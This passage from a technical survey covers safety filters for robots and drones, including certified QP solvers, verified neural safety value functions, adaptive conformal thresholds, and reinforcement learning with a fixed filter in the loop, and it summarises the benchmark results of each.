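Each actuator creates at most two bends, one where it leaves a limit and one where it reaches the other limit. With $n$ actuators, sorting up to $2n$ bends takes $O(n\log n)$ comparisons, and following the chain takes $O(n)$ further steps.

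A second algorithm avoids sorting but requires the proposal to respect the actuator limits. It first divides the correction ignoring the limits, which in the example gives 2 units each. The first actuator can supply only 1, so the algorithm fixes it there and divides the remaining 5 units between the other two. The second actuator's share now exceeds its limit of 2, so the algorithm fixes it at 2 and the third supplies the remaining 3. A fixed actuator never has to be released, so the algorithm needs at most $n$ passes of up to $O(n)$ operations each, or $O(n^2)$ in total.

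In a benchmark with 32 inputs, the median times were 0.054 ms for the first algorithm and 0.058 ms for the second, compared with more than 0.5 ms for two standard solvers in MATLAB. The first algorithm also solved all 1,920 feasible problems and detected all 640 infeasible ones. One of the standard solvers failed on seven problems, all of which required almost the full capacity of the actuators.

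A solution at the current step does not guarantee that one exists at the next. The designer still has to find a barrier that the actuators can always enforce. The barrier condition used here is the continuous-time one, which does not by itself ensure safety between samples.

### From a step count to an execution time

The bounds $O(n\log n)$ and $O(n^2)$ leave out constant factors and the hardware, so they don't give execution times. A processor may take longer on the same operation when it fetches data from slower memory, and an ordinary sorting routine follows different execution paths for different inputs.

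A designer can fix the number of operations by using a sorting network, which always performs the same comparisons, and by padding the list of bends to its full length. Analyzing the compiled program with an accurate model of the processor can then give a guaranteed time limit. The motor filter's bound is closer to what an engineer needs because it applies to particular hardware.

The time limit also has to include computing $a$ and $b$ from the measured state before the optimization. With a neural barrier, the time this takes can vary. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026), which describes a compiler for such barriers, identifies several sources of variation: comparisons inside the network, library routines for exponentials and logarithms, and the search through the bends of the QP.

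Rounding errors can also lead a computer to find that $a^\top u - b$ is zero or slightly positive when the exact value is negative. In the benchmark, the largest violation recorded with the ordinary check was about $6\times10^{-12}$, which is harmless for most machines but does not satisfy the theorem. The finite-step paper proposes interval arithmetic, which computes a guaranteed lower bound on the exact value. The filter accepts an input only if this bound is not negative. Some problems near the actuators' limits remain undecided, and the filter then needs a fallback.

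### Where linear models and stored tables stop working

The set-based barrier depends on linear dynamics, and an inverted pendulum is nonlinear because the torque from gravity is proportional to the sine of its angle from upright. Holding it at 60° takes 87% of the torque needed at 90°, and holding it at 30° takes 50%, which is more than half the torque needed at 60°. Halving both the state and the input therefore doesn't halve the next state, so the scaling proof fails. A designer can use a linear approximation and treat its error as a disturbance, but over a wide range of angles the necessary margin may leave little of the safe set.

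Piecewise affine models reduce that error by using more regions, but this gives the filter more cases to check and makes the safe set harder to find. The 2024 and 2025 experiments by He and colleagues used systems with only two to four states. The finite-step algorithms and the closed-form solution of Mestres and colleagues also work for nonlinear control-affine models, because they solve the QP at one state at a time. They solve the QP faster but do not help the designer find a valid barrier.

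Stored tables also become impractical as the numbers of states, inputs and constraints grow. Each additional side of the safe set adds a constraint to the QP, and the number of regions can grow combinatorially with the number of constraints. Wabersich and colleagues therefore recommend offline solutions for low-dimensional systems that need an answer within microseconds. For roughly 10 to 50 states, they suggest representing the safe set as a zonotope and solving the QP online, which takes milliseconds. They suggest the predictive version for sets too complicated to describe explicitly.

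## Filters learned without a model and how they are checked, 2019 to 2026

Filters with stored tables or certified solvers need a model that an engineer can write down. For a walking robot, there is often only a simulator, which takes a state and a command and returns the next state. Reinforcement learning can find a safety value in the simulator by trial and error. The resulting filter needs only a few network evaluations per step, but it has no proof of safety. Several groups have tried to recover part of the guarantee by verifying the trained network, training a quadratic program in its place, or adjusting the filter's threshold while the machine runs.

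### Learning the safety value from experience

HJ reachability sweeps a grid with a known model. Reinforcement learning instead records transitions, each consisting of a state $x$, an input $u$ and the next state $x^+$. It fits a network to $Q(x,u)$, the lowest safety margin $\ell$ that the machine will ever reach if it applies $u$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Values of zero or above mean safe here, as for the HJ value, although several of the papers use the opposite sign. The exact function satisfies

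$$Q(x,u) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u'} Q(x^+,u')\Big\}.$$

The filter accepts a proposal if $Q(x,u_p) \ge 0$. Like an SACBF, it needs no model online.

Training a network on this equation directly can fail because the equation also has wrong solutions. For the car driving towards a wall, a network that outputs −100 m everywhere satisfies it perfectly. In 2019 Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, recount:

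$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u'} Q(x^+,u')\Big\}.$$

An error of 1 m in the next value now changes the right side by at most $\gamma$ metres. Repeated updates therefore shrink the error and converge to a single solution.

That solution is no longer the true safety value, because it mixes the present margin into the future one. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and steps of 0.1 s, the exact solution for the car at 10 m/s is 1.3 m too high. A car 9 m from the wall then looks safe, although it needs 10 m to stop. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 reduces this overestimate to about 7 cm, but each update may then remove only 0.1% of the remaining difference between the learned estimate and the exact solution.

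*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by training on the worst margin observed over a random number of steps. One parameter sets the length of the lookahead and another ensures convergence. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that does not shift the boundary of the safe set. Both methods remove an error in the equation, but the network's approximation error remains.

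### Results on legged robots

Learned values have worked on machines with far too many state variables for a grid. *MAGICS* (2024) trained a filter for a quadruped with 36 state variables against a simulated adversary. The filter kept the real robot standing for 25 seconds while people tugged at it with a peak force above 120 N.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters based on a learned value on a simulated 36-state quadruped. A switching filter kept the robot safe in 38% of 50 trials, and a filter that limited how fast the value could fall kept it safe in all 50. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16%. Both filters would protect the same safe set if the value were exact, so the gap probably comes from errors in the learned value or backup policy. These errors matter most at the boundary of the safe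 set, and the switching filter does not act until the robot reaches it.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) replaced the online search for a safe input with a second network. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected region, the filter achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered task reward. They describe the learned condition as a practical estimate and not a formal certificate, because of the discount and the approximation errors.

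### Verifying a trained value function

A network doesn't have to equal the HJ value to be a valid certificate. Yang and colleagues fix a backup policy $\pi_b$ and check two conditions for every state in a chosen region:

$$\hat V(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell(x) \ge 0, \qquad \hat V(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \hat V\big(f(x,\pi_b(x))\big) \ge 0.$$

The first condition excludes states that already violate a constraint, and the second makes the set invariant under the backup policy. If both hold, the discount and the approximation error can shrink the certified set but cannot make the certificate unsafe.

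The check relies on each hidden neuron outputting $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the neuron is either off or linear. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can search for a state that breaks a condition. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) searches over all the on-off patterns and discards most of them in groups. For a nonlinear system, the second condition contains the value network twice and a network for the dynamics once. If both networks have 64 hidden neurons, that gives 192 on-off choices.

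If the verifier finds a counterexample, training continues with that state added to the data. Yang and colleagues obtained verified networks for nine systems with two to six state variables. The last, successful verification took 0.5 to 312 seconds. Without a training penalty that reduces the number of linear pieces, three of the nine systems exceeded a two-hour limit. The verified sets contained 40% to 96% of the states from which the backup policy was safe.

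*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that reduced the number of failed verifications. The method uses decision trees to find regions that probably contain violations and samples training states from them, whereas earlier training searched for single counterexamples. The table shows average total times over three runs, and the share of safe states in the sets found with the new method.

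| System | State variables | Earlier search | Search by regions | Safe states certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 219 s | 108 s | 97% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 5,793 s | 1,287 s | 95% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8,326 s | 1,970 s | 45% |
| Model race car | 4 | None within 150 min | 1,729 s | 62% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 7,955 s | 1,732 s | 70% |

The averages are rough. For the unicycle and the arm, the standard deviation of the earlier method's time was larger than its mean.

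Clement and colleagues then used the race car's certificate as a filter. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the car collided in all five with the unfiltered controller, in four with the backup policy alone, and in none with the filter. Five runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of 45% with the filter. The filter overrode the controller in 58% of steps on average. The car also avoided six obstacles on a real track.

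The proof applies to narrower conditions than these tests. It assumes that the network fitted to the closed-loop dynamics is exact inside the certified set, and the verified model of the race car assumes a constant corridor width. In the tests, the car also braked whenever its predicted state left the certified set, a case the theorem excludes. The filter also needs a model, because it must predict the next state before it can evaluate $\hat V$.

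### The verifiable Q-filter

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, verify a function of the state and input, so that the online filter needs no model. Two conditions have to hold for every pair with $Q(x,u) \ge 0$:

$$\ell(x) \ge 0, \qquad \text{and some } u' \in U \text{ gives } Q(f(x,u),u') \ge 0.$$

If the filter accepts $u$, the second condition guarantees that it can accept some input at the next state, and the first condition then implies that this state satisfies the constraints. By induction, the machine stays safe as long as the filter applies only accepted inputs.

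An ordinary network has trouble representing such a function because state and input multiply each other. For the car, the next safety margin contains the term $-0.02\,v\,a$, the product of speed and acceleration. Li and colleagues therefore use two small networks, one that receives the state and one that receives both state and input. Each produces eight numbers, and $Q$ is the sum of their products:

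$$Q(x,u) = Z_1(x)^\top Z_2(x,u).$$

The products turn the MILP into a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which is solved with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. To avoid searching over $u'$, the verifier uses a policy $\pi_\phi$ trained to find the safest input and checks $Q(x^+,\pi_\phi(x^+)) \ge 0$ instead. If this inequality holds, a suitable $u'$ exists. If it fails, the policy may have missed one, so the verifier can reject a valid certificate but cannot accept an invalid one. The filter can also use the verified policy as a fallback, applying $\pi_\phi(x)$ without a search when a proposal fails the check.

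Li and colleagues tested four simulated systems: a mass moving along a line, a mass moving in a plane, a unicycle and a two-joint arm. The networks had three to six inputs, including both state variables and commands; the arm, for example, has four state variables and two commands. The baseline was a single fully connected network trained in the same way. The table gives the reported sizes of the safe sets.

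| System | Baseline, after fine-tuning | Baseline, verified | Product network, after fine-tuning | Product network, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 |
| Mass in a plane | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Two-joint arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 |

The baseline removed its counterexamples by classifying nearly every state as unsafe, which satisfies both conditions but makes the filter useless. The new network avoided this, but verification still shrank its safe set by between a tenth and a third.

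These experiments measure how permissive the certificate is, not how the filter performs with a controller, so they include no violation rates. Li and colleagues also report no running times, but one evaluation with 2,560 parameters takes only a few thousand multiplications, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. The filter runs without a model, but verifying it requires the model $f$. If the robot's real dynamics differ from $f$, the filter will still run, but its guarantee will not be valid.

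### A quadratic program trained by reinforcement learning

For a linear system $x^+ = Ax+Bu$, a predictive safety filter solves a QP whose constraints come from the model. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the QP but learn its constraints. Their filter solves

$$\min_y \tfrac12 y^\top P y + q^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Hy + W_b x + b_b \ge 0,$$

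where the first entries of $y$ are the input to apply and $q$ contains the proposal. Reinforcement learning chooses $H$, $W_b$ and $b_b$, with penalties for violations and for changing the proposal. The filter runs about ten iterations of a standard solver, and the training adjusts the constraints so that ten are usually enough.

After training, the designer can ask whether a set $\{x : Gx \le c\}$ inside the constraints is invariant under this filter. The certificate looks for the worst case:

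$$z^* = \min_{x,\,u_p}\; \min_i\; \big(c - G(Ax+Bu)\big)_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gx \le c,$$

where $u$ is the filter's answer to the proposal $u_p$. The number $z^*$ is the smallest distance, in the units of each constraint, that the next state keeps from any side of the set. If $z^* \ge 0$, no proposal can drive the state out.

Computing $z^*$ is difficult because $u$ is itself the solution of an optimization problem. Yin and colleagues replace that problem with its optimality conditions, which are exact for a convex QP. These conditions require each constraint to be active or its multiplier to be zero, which makes the combined problem nonconvex and hard to solve exactly. They therefore propose a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem that gives a lower bound on $z^*$. A lower bound of zero or more proves safety, but a negative one is inconclusive.

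The theorem assumes that the QP has a solution and that the solver finds it exactly. The minimization excludes states where the learned constraints contradict each other, so the designer has to rule out such states separately. The solver also may not reach the optimum in ten iterations, in which case the certificate applies to a different input from the one the machine receives. To keep the proof, the designer has to let the solver converge, which makes the filter somewhat slower.

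For a nonlinear system, the certificate covers only the linear approximation. If the approximation predicted a cart-pole's next state with an error of at most $e$ in each constraint, $z^* \ge e$ would be enough for safety, since the real state would still lie inside the set. Yin and colleagues provide no such error bound and leave uncertain dynamics to future work. They also report no computed value of the certificate for any of their three systems, so the evidence for safety is experimental.

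The tests used a simulated cart-pole with its full nonlinear dynamics and added increasingly strong noise to the proposed commands, with 100 episodes for each setting. The table gives the share of time steps in which the cart-pole violated a constraint.

| Task and noise level | No filter | Model-based PSF | Ordinary network | Learned QP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, 5 | 78.67% | 0% | 7.37% | 0% |
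| Balancing, 8 | 85.31% | No solution | 9.56% | 0% |
| Tracking, 5 | 23.31% | 68.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Tracking, 8 | 97.33% | No solution | 0.67% | 0% |

The learned QP needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 87,000 for the ordinary network and 2.2 million for the PSF. Yin and colleagues do not report computation times in seconds.

The comparison with the ordinary network is good evidence that the QP structure helps on the cart-pole, but the comparison with the PSF is weaker. On the cart-pole, the PSF used a linearized model without margins for the linearization error. It also failed on a double integrator, whose dynamics are exactly linear. Yin and colleagues blame the short horizon, but recursive feasibility holds for any horizon, so their baseline more likely lacked a valid terminal set or started from states with no feasible plan.

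### A threshold that adapts to prediction errors

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, monitor the learned value's errors during operation but do not verify it. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, works with camera images, which a network compresses into a state $x$. The usual switching filter hands control to a learned backup policy when the learned value $Q(x,u_p)$ falls below a fixed threshold. Adaptive Conformal Filtering instead raises the threshold after bad predictions and lowers it after good ones.

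One step after applying $u_t$, the filter can compute the value that $Q(x_t,u_t)$ should have had:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x_t) + \gamma\min\{\ell(x_t),\, V(x_{t+1})\}, \qquad V(x) = \max_u Q(x,u).$$

The score $S_t = \max\{Q(x_t,u_t) - R_t,\, 0\}$ measures how far the prediction was too optimistic. The filter keeps all past scores and chooses an allowance $q_t$ that a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of them do not exceed. It accepts the proposal only if

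$$Q(x_t,u_p) - q_t \ge \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive margin. If the allowance turns out to be large enough, this condition ensures $V(x_{t+1}) \ge \varepsilon$. If not, the filter records an error, $e_t = 1$; otherwise $e_t = 0$. It then updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\lambda$ a step size. An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and so raises the next allowance.

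The long-run bound follows from adding up these updates, an argument from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. After $T$ steps,

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - e_t), \quad\text{so}\quad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

The value $\alpha_t$ can never fall below $-\lambda$. A single update lowers it by less than $\lambda$, and once it is negative the filter makes the allowance infinite. An error is then impossible, so the next update raises $\alpha_t$. Therefore

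$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t \le \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

The proof assumes nothing about the data, the dynamics or the quality of the network. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the proven upper bound is 125 errors in 600 steps.

### Why the error rate does not bound crashes

Just one of those 125 errors may cause a crash. If the filter wrongly accepts full acceleration when the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the car can no longer stop in time. One error in 600 steps is a rate of 0.17%, far below the 20% target.

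A crash can also happen without any recorded error, because $R_t$ comes from the same learned functions as the prediction. If a camera image does not show a glass door, both $Q(x_t,u_t)$ and the next value $V(x_{t+1})$ indicate a clear path, and they match at every step until the robot hits the door. Conversely, an unexpected drop in value from 20 to 15 may count as an error even though the robot is in no danger.

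When the filter intervenes, it relies on a backup policy that nobody has proved safe. Huriot and colleagues acknowledge this and call their guarantee soft. The bound also averages over all steps, including those under the backup policy. If the filter uses the controller's commands in 58% of steps, all the permitted errors could occur in those steps, and a 20% target would allow an error rate of almost 35% for those commands.

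The experiments count steps in which the learned value was too low, rather than collisions. In the first experiment, a simulated car steered towards a goal past two obstacles. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps, with the number of steps under the backup policy in brackets.

| Disturbance | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 (10.2) | 0.0 (22.3) |
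| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 (18.4) | 1.7 (25.7) |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 (13.9) | 2.0 (22.2) |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 (18.2) | 2.4 (25.7) |

The adaptive filter intervened more often in every row, so a higher fixed threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement. The second experiment, a harder navigation task with 25 runs of 1,000 steps, is more convincing because the two filters used the backup policy about equally often (424 steps for the adaptive filter with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 435 for the fixed one). The adaptive filter had 36 low-value steps, compared with 140 for the fixed filter and 287 without a filter. With either filter, the robot reached about 1.2 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without one.

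Huriot and colleagues report no computing times. The adaptive threshold adds little computation, because at each step the filter only inserts one number into a sorted list and reads off a quantile. Processing the camera image probably takes most of the computation.

### What retraining does to each guarantee

Retraining the learning controller affects none of these guarantees, because they hold for any sequence of proposals. But if the filter is a verified network, retraining it invalidates the proof, which no longer applies once any weight changes, even if the new data made the network more accurate. The designer then has to verify the network again and may have to repair new counterexamples. For the six-state arm, Yang and colleagues needed 15 verifications before one succeeded.

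| Filter | Offline check | Cost of the check | After retraining the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified state value | MILP over all states in a region | 2 to 33 minutes, including training repairs, for Clement and colleagues | Repeat |
| Verifiable Q-filter | Quadratic mixed-integer program over states and inputs | Not reported | Repeat |
| Learned QP | Semidefinite relaxation for a linear model | Not reported | Repeat |
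| Adaptive Conformal Filtering | None | None | Bound still holds |

The adaptive filter's bound still holds, even if a designer replaces the network during a run, because its proof uses only the update rule. The stored scores would then describe the old network, so the allowance might be wrong for a while, but the resulting errors would count towards the same long-run limit.

A change in the machine also invalidates the offline proofs. If a robot's brakes wear, the designer has to fit a new model and verify the filter against it, even if the network stays the same. This could take a night for a small system. None of these groups has verified a filter for more than six state variables, so designers still have to rely on tests for quadrupeds and humanoids, the robots that most need a learned filter.

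## Training a policy with a fixed filter in the loop, 2018 to 2026

A verified filter's proof still holds after the controller is retrained, but not after the filter itself is. A designer can therefore build one filter, leave it unchanged and train a reinforcement learning policy whose actions pass through it. The machine stays safe from the first training step, and each step requires one filter call. It is less obvious that the policy can still learn well when the filter keeps changing the actions it chooses.

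### One training step

In each step, the policy proposes an input $u_p$ for the current state $x$, and the filter turns it into a safe input $u_s = \Phi(x,u_p)$. The machine or simulator applies $u_s$, moves to the next state $x^+$ and returns a reward $r$. The learner stores a record of the step and later uses many of these records to improve the policy.

The record can contain the proposed or the corrected input:

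$$(x,\,u_p,\,r,\,x^+) \quad\text{or}\quad (x,\,u_s,\,r,\,x^+).$$

The record with $u_p$ correctly describes the filtered environment, in which the filter is part of the machine, while the record with $u_s$ correctly describes the machine without a filter.

On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from actions that the current policy generated, so they have to store the policy's proposed action rather than the filter's correction, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where full braking at −5 m/s² is the only safe input, and the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The corrected input lies ten standard deviations from the mean, so this policy would practically never have drawn it. A policy gradient weights each record by $(u-\mu)/\sigma^2$,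 which has a magnitude of about 2 for a typical proposal and 20 for the corrected input. Storing the corrected input would give much larger updates that no longer follow the gradient of the expected reward.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can store either input. Storing $u_s$ treats the filter as an expert to learn from, but the learner's value estimate, the critic, is then never trained on unsafe inputs, so its values for them are guesswork. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that projecting inputs onto a safe set generally disrupts Q-learning, an off-policy method, unless the designer adapts the algorithm. They also found that simple corrections remove the bias in policy gradients.

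In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), storing the safe action helped when the filter chose the safe action nearest the policy's proposal and hurt when it substituted an unrelated one. This is probably because a substitute differs more from anything the policy would do. The paper recommends storing the safe action only with off-policy methods, and its best results came from storing the proposal with a penalty for the correction.

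### Why the guarantee survives every update

A fixed filter's guarantee has the form

$$\Phi(x,u_p) \in U \ \text{ and }\ f(x,\Phi(x,u_p)) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every proposal } u_p.$$

The filter's safety guarantee does not depend on the policy's weights. Updating the policy between two steps changes only the actions it proposes, and the guarantee already covers those. Wabersich and Zeilinger trained a simulated quadrotor this way in 2018.

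The argument holds only if the designer meets three conditions. Exploration noise must be added before the filter, because noise added afterwards could make a safe input unsafe. Every episode must start in $S$. The filter must not change, since refitting it during learning requires a separate argument.

A starting state drawn at random from the constraint set is not always in $S$. If the car starts anywhere up to 20 m from the wall at any speed up to 10 m/s, one start in six is too fast to stop before the wall. To exclude such states, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues check each drawn state with the predictive filter and draw again if it finds no backup plan.

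### Corrections that carry no information

A filter can remove the differences in reward that a learner needs to improve its policy. Suppose the largest safe acceleration in some state is 1 m/s² and the best one is −1 m/s², but the policy proposes 4 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5. The filter changes almost every proposal to 1 m/s², so these proposals all earn the same reward. Learning that less acceleration is better would require sampling a value below 1 m/s², which is more than six standard deviations below the policy's mean.

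Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They prove that a perfect critic has zero gradient in the direction of the filter's correction. An imperfect critic can have a nonzero gradient there, which may be why training often works anyway.

The usual remedy is to penalize the correction:

$$r_\alpha = r - \alpha\,\|u_p-u_s\|^2.$$

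In the example, the penalty is $9\alpha$ for a proposal of 4 and $6.25\alpha$ for a proposal of 3.5, so the policy moves towards the safe range. A constant penalty for every intervention would not favour the proposal closer to that range. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also got their best results with the squared correction.

In theory, penalising unsafe proposals does not lower the best performance a policy can reach, because the policy can propose the corrected input itself, which moves the machine identically and avoids the penalty. During training, however, the policy adds random noise to its choices. If it aims at the limit of the safe range, about half its proposals land outside and incur a penalty, so it learns to stay away from the limit. This reduces performance most when the best behaviour runs along the limit. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, a penalty clearly improved a noisy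 policy on a pendulum and a quadrotor but slightly harmed it on a navigation task whose shortest path passes close to obstacles.

A designer can leave the filter in the environment or make it the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value. For noisy policies with a critic that rates only states, even the individual updates are identical, but the arrangements differ for deterministic policies. With a single control input, an active filter's output does not change when the policy's proposed action changes, so the derivative through the filter is exactly zero. Training through the filter without a remedy for this often failed to converge on the more complex of four simulated tasks. With an extra penalty term, it matched or beat training with the filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long.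 Leaving the filter in the environment is therefore the better default when the filter has to solve an optimization problem.

### The 2024 ablation

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training, separately and together: filtering the actions, penalizing the filter's corrections and starting episodes only from safe states. The policy had to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone with 12 state variables, once around a figure-eight in 5 seconds. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon ran at 50 Hz. The reward was at most 1 per step, or 250 per flight. The team trained each PPO variant five times and tested it from 100 safe starting states.

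In the table, the policies trained with the filter use all three changes, with different penalty weights $\alpha$. The others were trained without a filter, and one of them received a penalty of 0.1 for each step in violation.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
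| No filter, violation penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The fall in violations is the clearest result. Filtering the actions produced most of it, and safe starts removed many of the remaining violations. The gain in return is less certain, because it is 7% over the plain baseline but only 2% over the baseline with a violation penalty, and returns varied by about 14 to 17 points between runs and starting states. Training with the filter also reduced chattering, and the inputs became smoother as $\alpha$ grew.

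Whether the filter slows training depends on the target return. With filtered actions and safe starts, the policies passed a return of 200 in 40% of the steps that standard training needed, but each step took about five times as long, so training took roughly twice the time. They reached 80% of their final return in about a tenth of the steps and about half the time of standard training. Safe starts alone add the least computation, because the filter then does not run during the episode.

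The remaining 0.22% comes from softened constraints, which let planned states exceed their limits for a penalty. If the penalty is too low, the optimizer may allow a small violation instead of making a large correction. With 2,200 steps per million in violation, this version of the filter did not provide the theory's hard guarantee. The final tests with the filter had no violations.

### The drone simulator used for the hardware tests

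For flights on a real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a simulator that also runs the drone's internal software. Each step took about 14.3 ms without the filter and 16.4 ms with it, a slowdown of about 15%, compared with a factor of five before. They attribute the difference to the slower simulator. The filter also took less time to compute, adding about 2 ms per step instead of the earlier 9 ms, because it planned only 10 steps ahead with a linear model of six state variables.

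With $\alpha=1$, the policy achieved a return of 316.1 out of a possible 375 on the real drone, compared with 263.5 for the plain baseline and 311.7 for a baseline with a strong violation penalty. All three flew with the filter. In training, however, 6.3% of steps violated a constraint. The simulation included random disturbances, the constraints were again soft, and the filter's error bound was too small. The bound was set to 0.052, the mean model error plus three standard deviations, because the largest measured errors, up to 0.127, were outliers. The invariance proof therefore does not cover this experiment. The real drone flew only finished policies, so the tests do not show that the method is ready for training on hardware.

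### Taking the filter away after training

A policy trained with a safety filter can depend heavily on it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter in the simulated figure-eight, the average return of the policy trained with a penalty of $\alpha=1$ fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The filter had prevented the policy's unsafe actions from being carried out during training, so without it the policy soon reached states it had not met before. The policy trained with a larger penalty, $\alpha=10$, depended less on the filter and still had an average return of 210.7 without it, but the return varied much more and the drone still violated its constraints.

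Some designers still want to remove the filter after training to save computing time. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy with a barrier filter and a penalty, then deploy the policy without the filter. Their filter uses the closed-form solution for one linear constraint, so it runs easily in 4,096 parallel simulations. Training for 1,500 steps in that many simulations takes at least six million filter calls. These calls would take more than 15 hours if they ran one after another and each took the 9 ms that the predictive filter added.

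The closed-form solution comes from the continuous-time barrier condition, while the simulator moves in steps of length $\Delta t$. For a robot whose input is its velocity, Yang and colleagues prove that

$$h(x_k) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h(x_0) - \frac{\mu}{\alpha\Delta t},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the barrier's gain and $\mu$ bounds the error of the linear approximation over one step. Since $\mu$ shrinks faster than $\Delta t$, the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. For any particular step length, the theorem still permits a small violation. It also assumes a smooth barrier, whereas the barrier in their navigation test is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has kinks.

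In that test, a point robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Training with the filter alone gave a worse unfiltered policy than training with no protection. The penalty alone made the policy about as safe as the penalty and filter combined, since 91.9% and 92.7% are too close to tell apart with 1,000 layouts. The combination had a clearer advantage when random disturbances acted on the robot, 91.7% against 87.6%. Removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%.

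Yang and colleagues also deployed unfiltered policies on a real humanoid. The robot climbed 30 cm steps and avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. They argue that noisy state estimates make a runtime filter hard to use on such a robot. That is a fair practical reason, but it leaves test results as the only evidence that the deployed policy is safe. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), by contrast, competing robots each keep the filter they trained with, and their policies learn tactics that rarely trigger an override.

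### When filtering costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit what a policy can learn, a common worry about filters. Let $S^*$ be the largest safe set and $U^*(x)$ the set of inputs at state $x$ that are certain to keep the next state in $S^*$. A perfect filter leaves every input in $U^*(x)$ unchanged and maps every other input to one in $U^*(x)$.

The proof compares the best value $V_F$ that any policy can achieve in the filtered environment with the best value $V^*$ among policies that never risk a violation. With a discount factor $\gamma<1$, they satisfy

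$$V_F(x) = \max_{u_p \in U}\Big\{r(x,\Phi(x,u_p)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_F(x^+)\big]\Big\},$$

$$V^*(x) = \max_{u \in U^*(x)}\Big\{r(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(x^+)\big]\Big\}.$$

As $u_p$ ranges over $U$, the filtered input $\Phi(x,u_p)$ ranges over exactly $U^*(x)$, so both maxima are taken over the same inputs and the two equations are the same. This equation has only one bounded solution, so $V_F = V^*$. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return, as long as the same filter is used at deployment.

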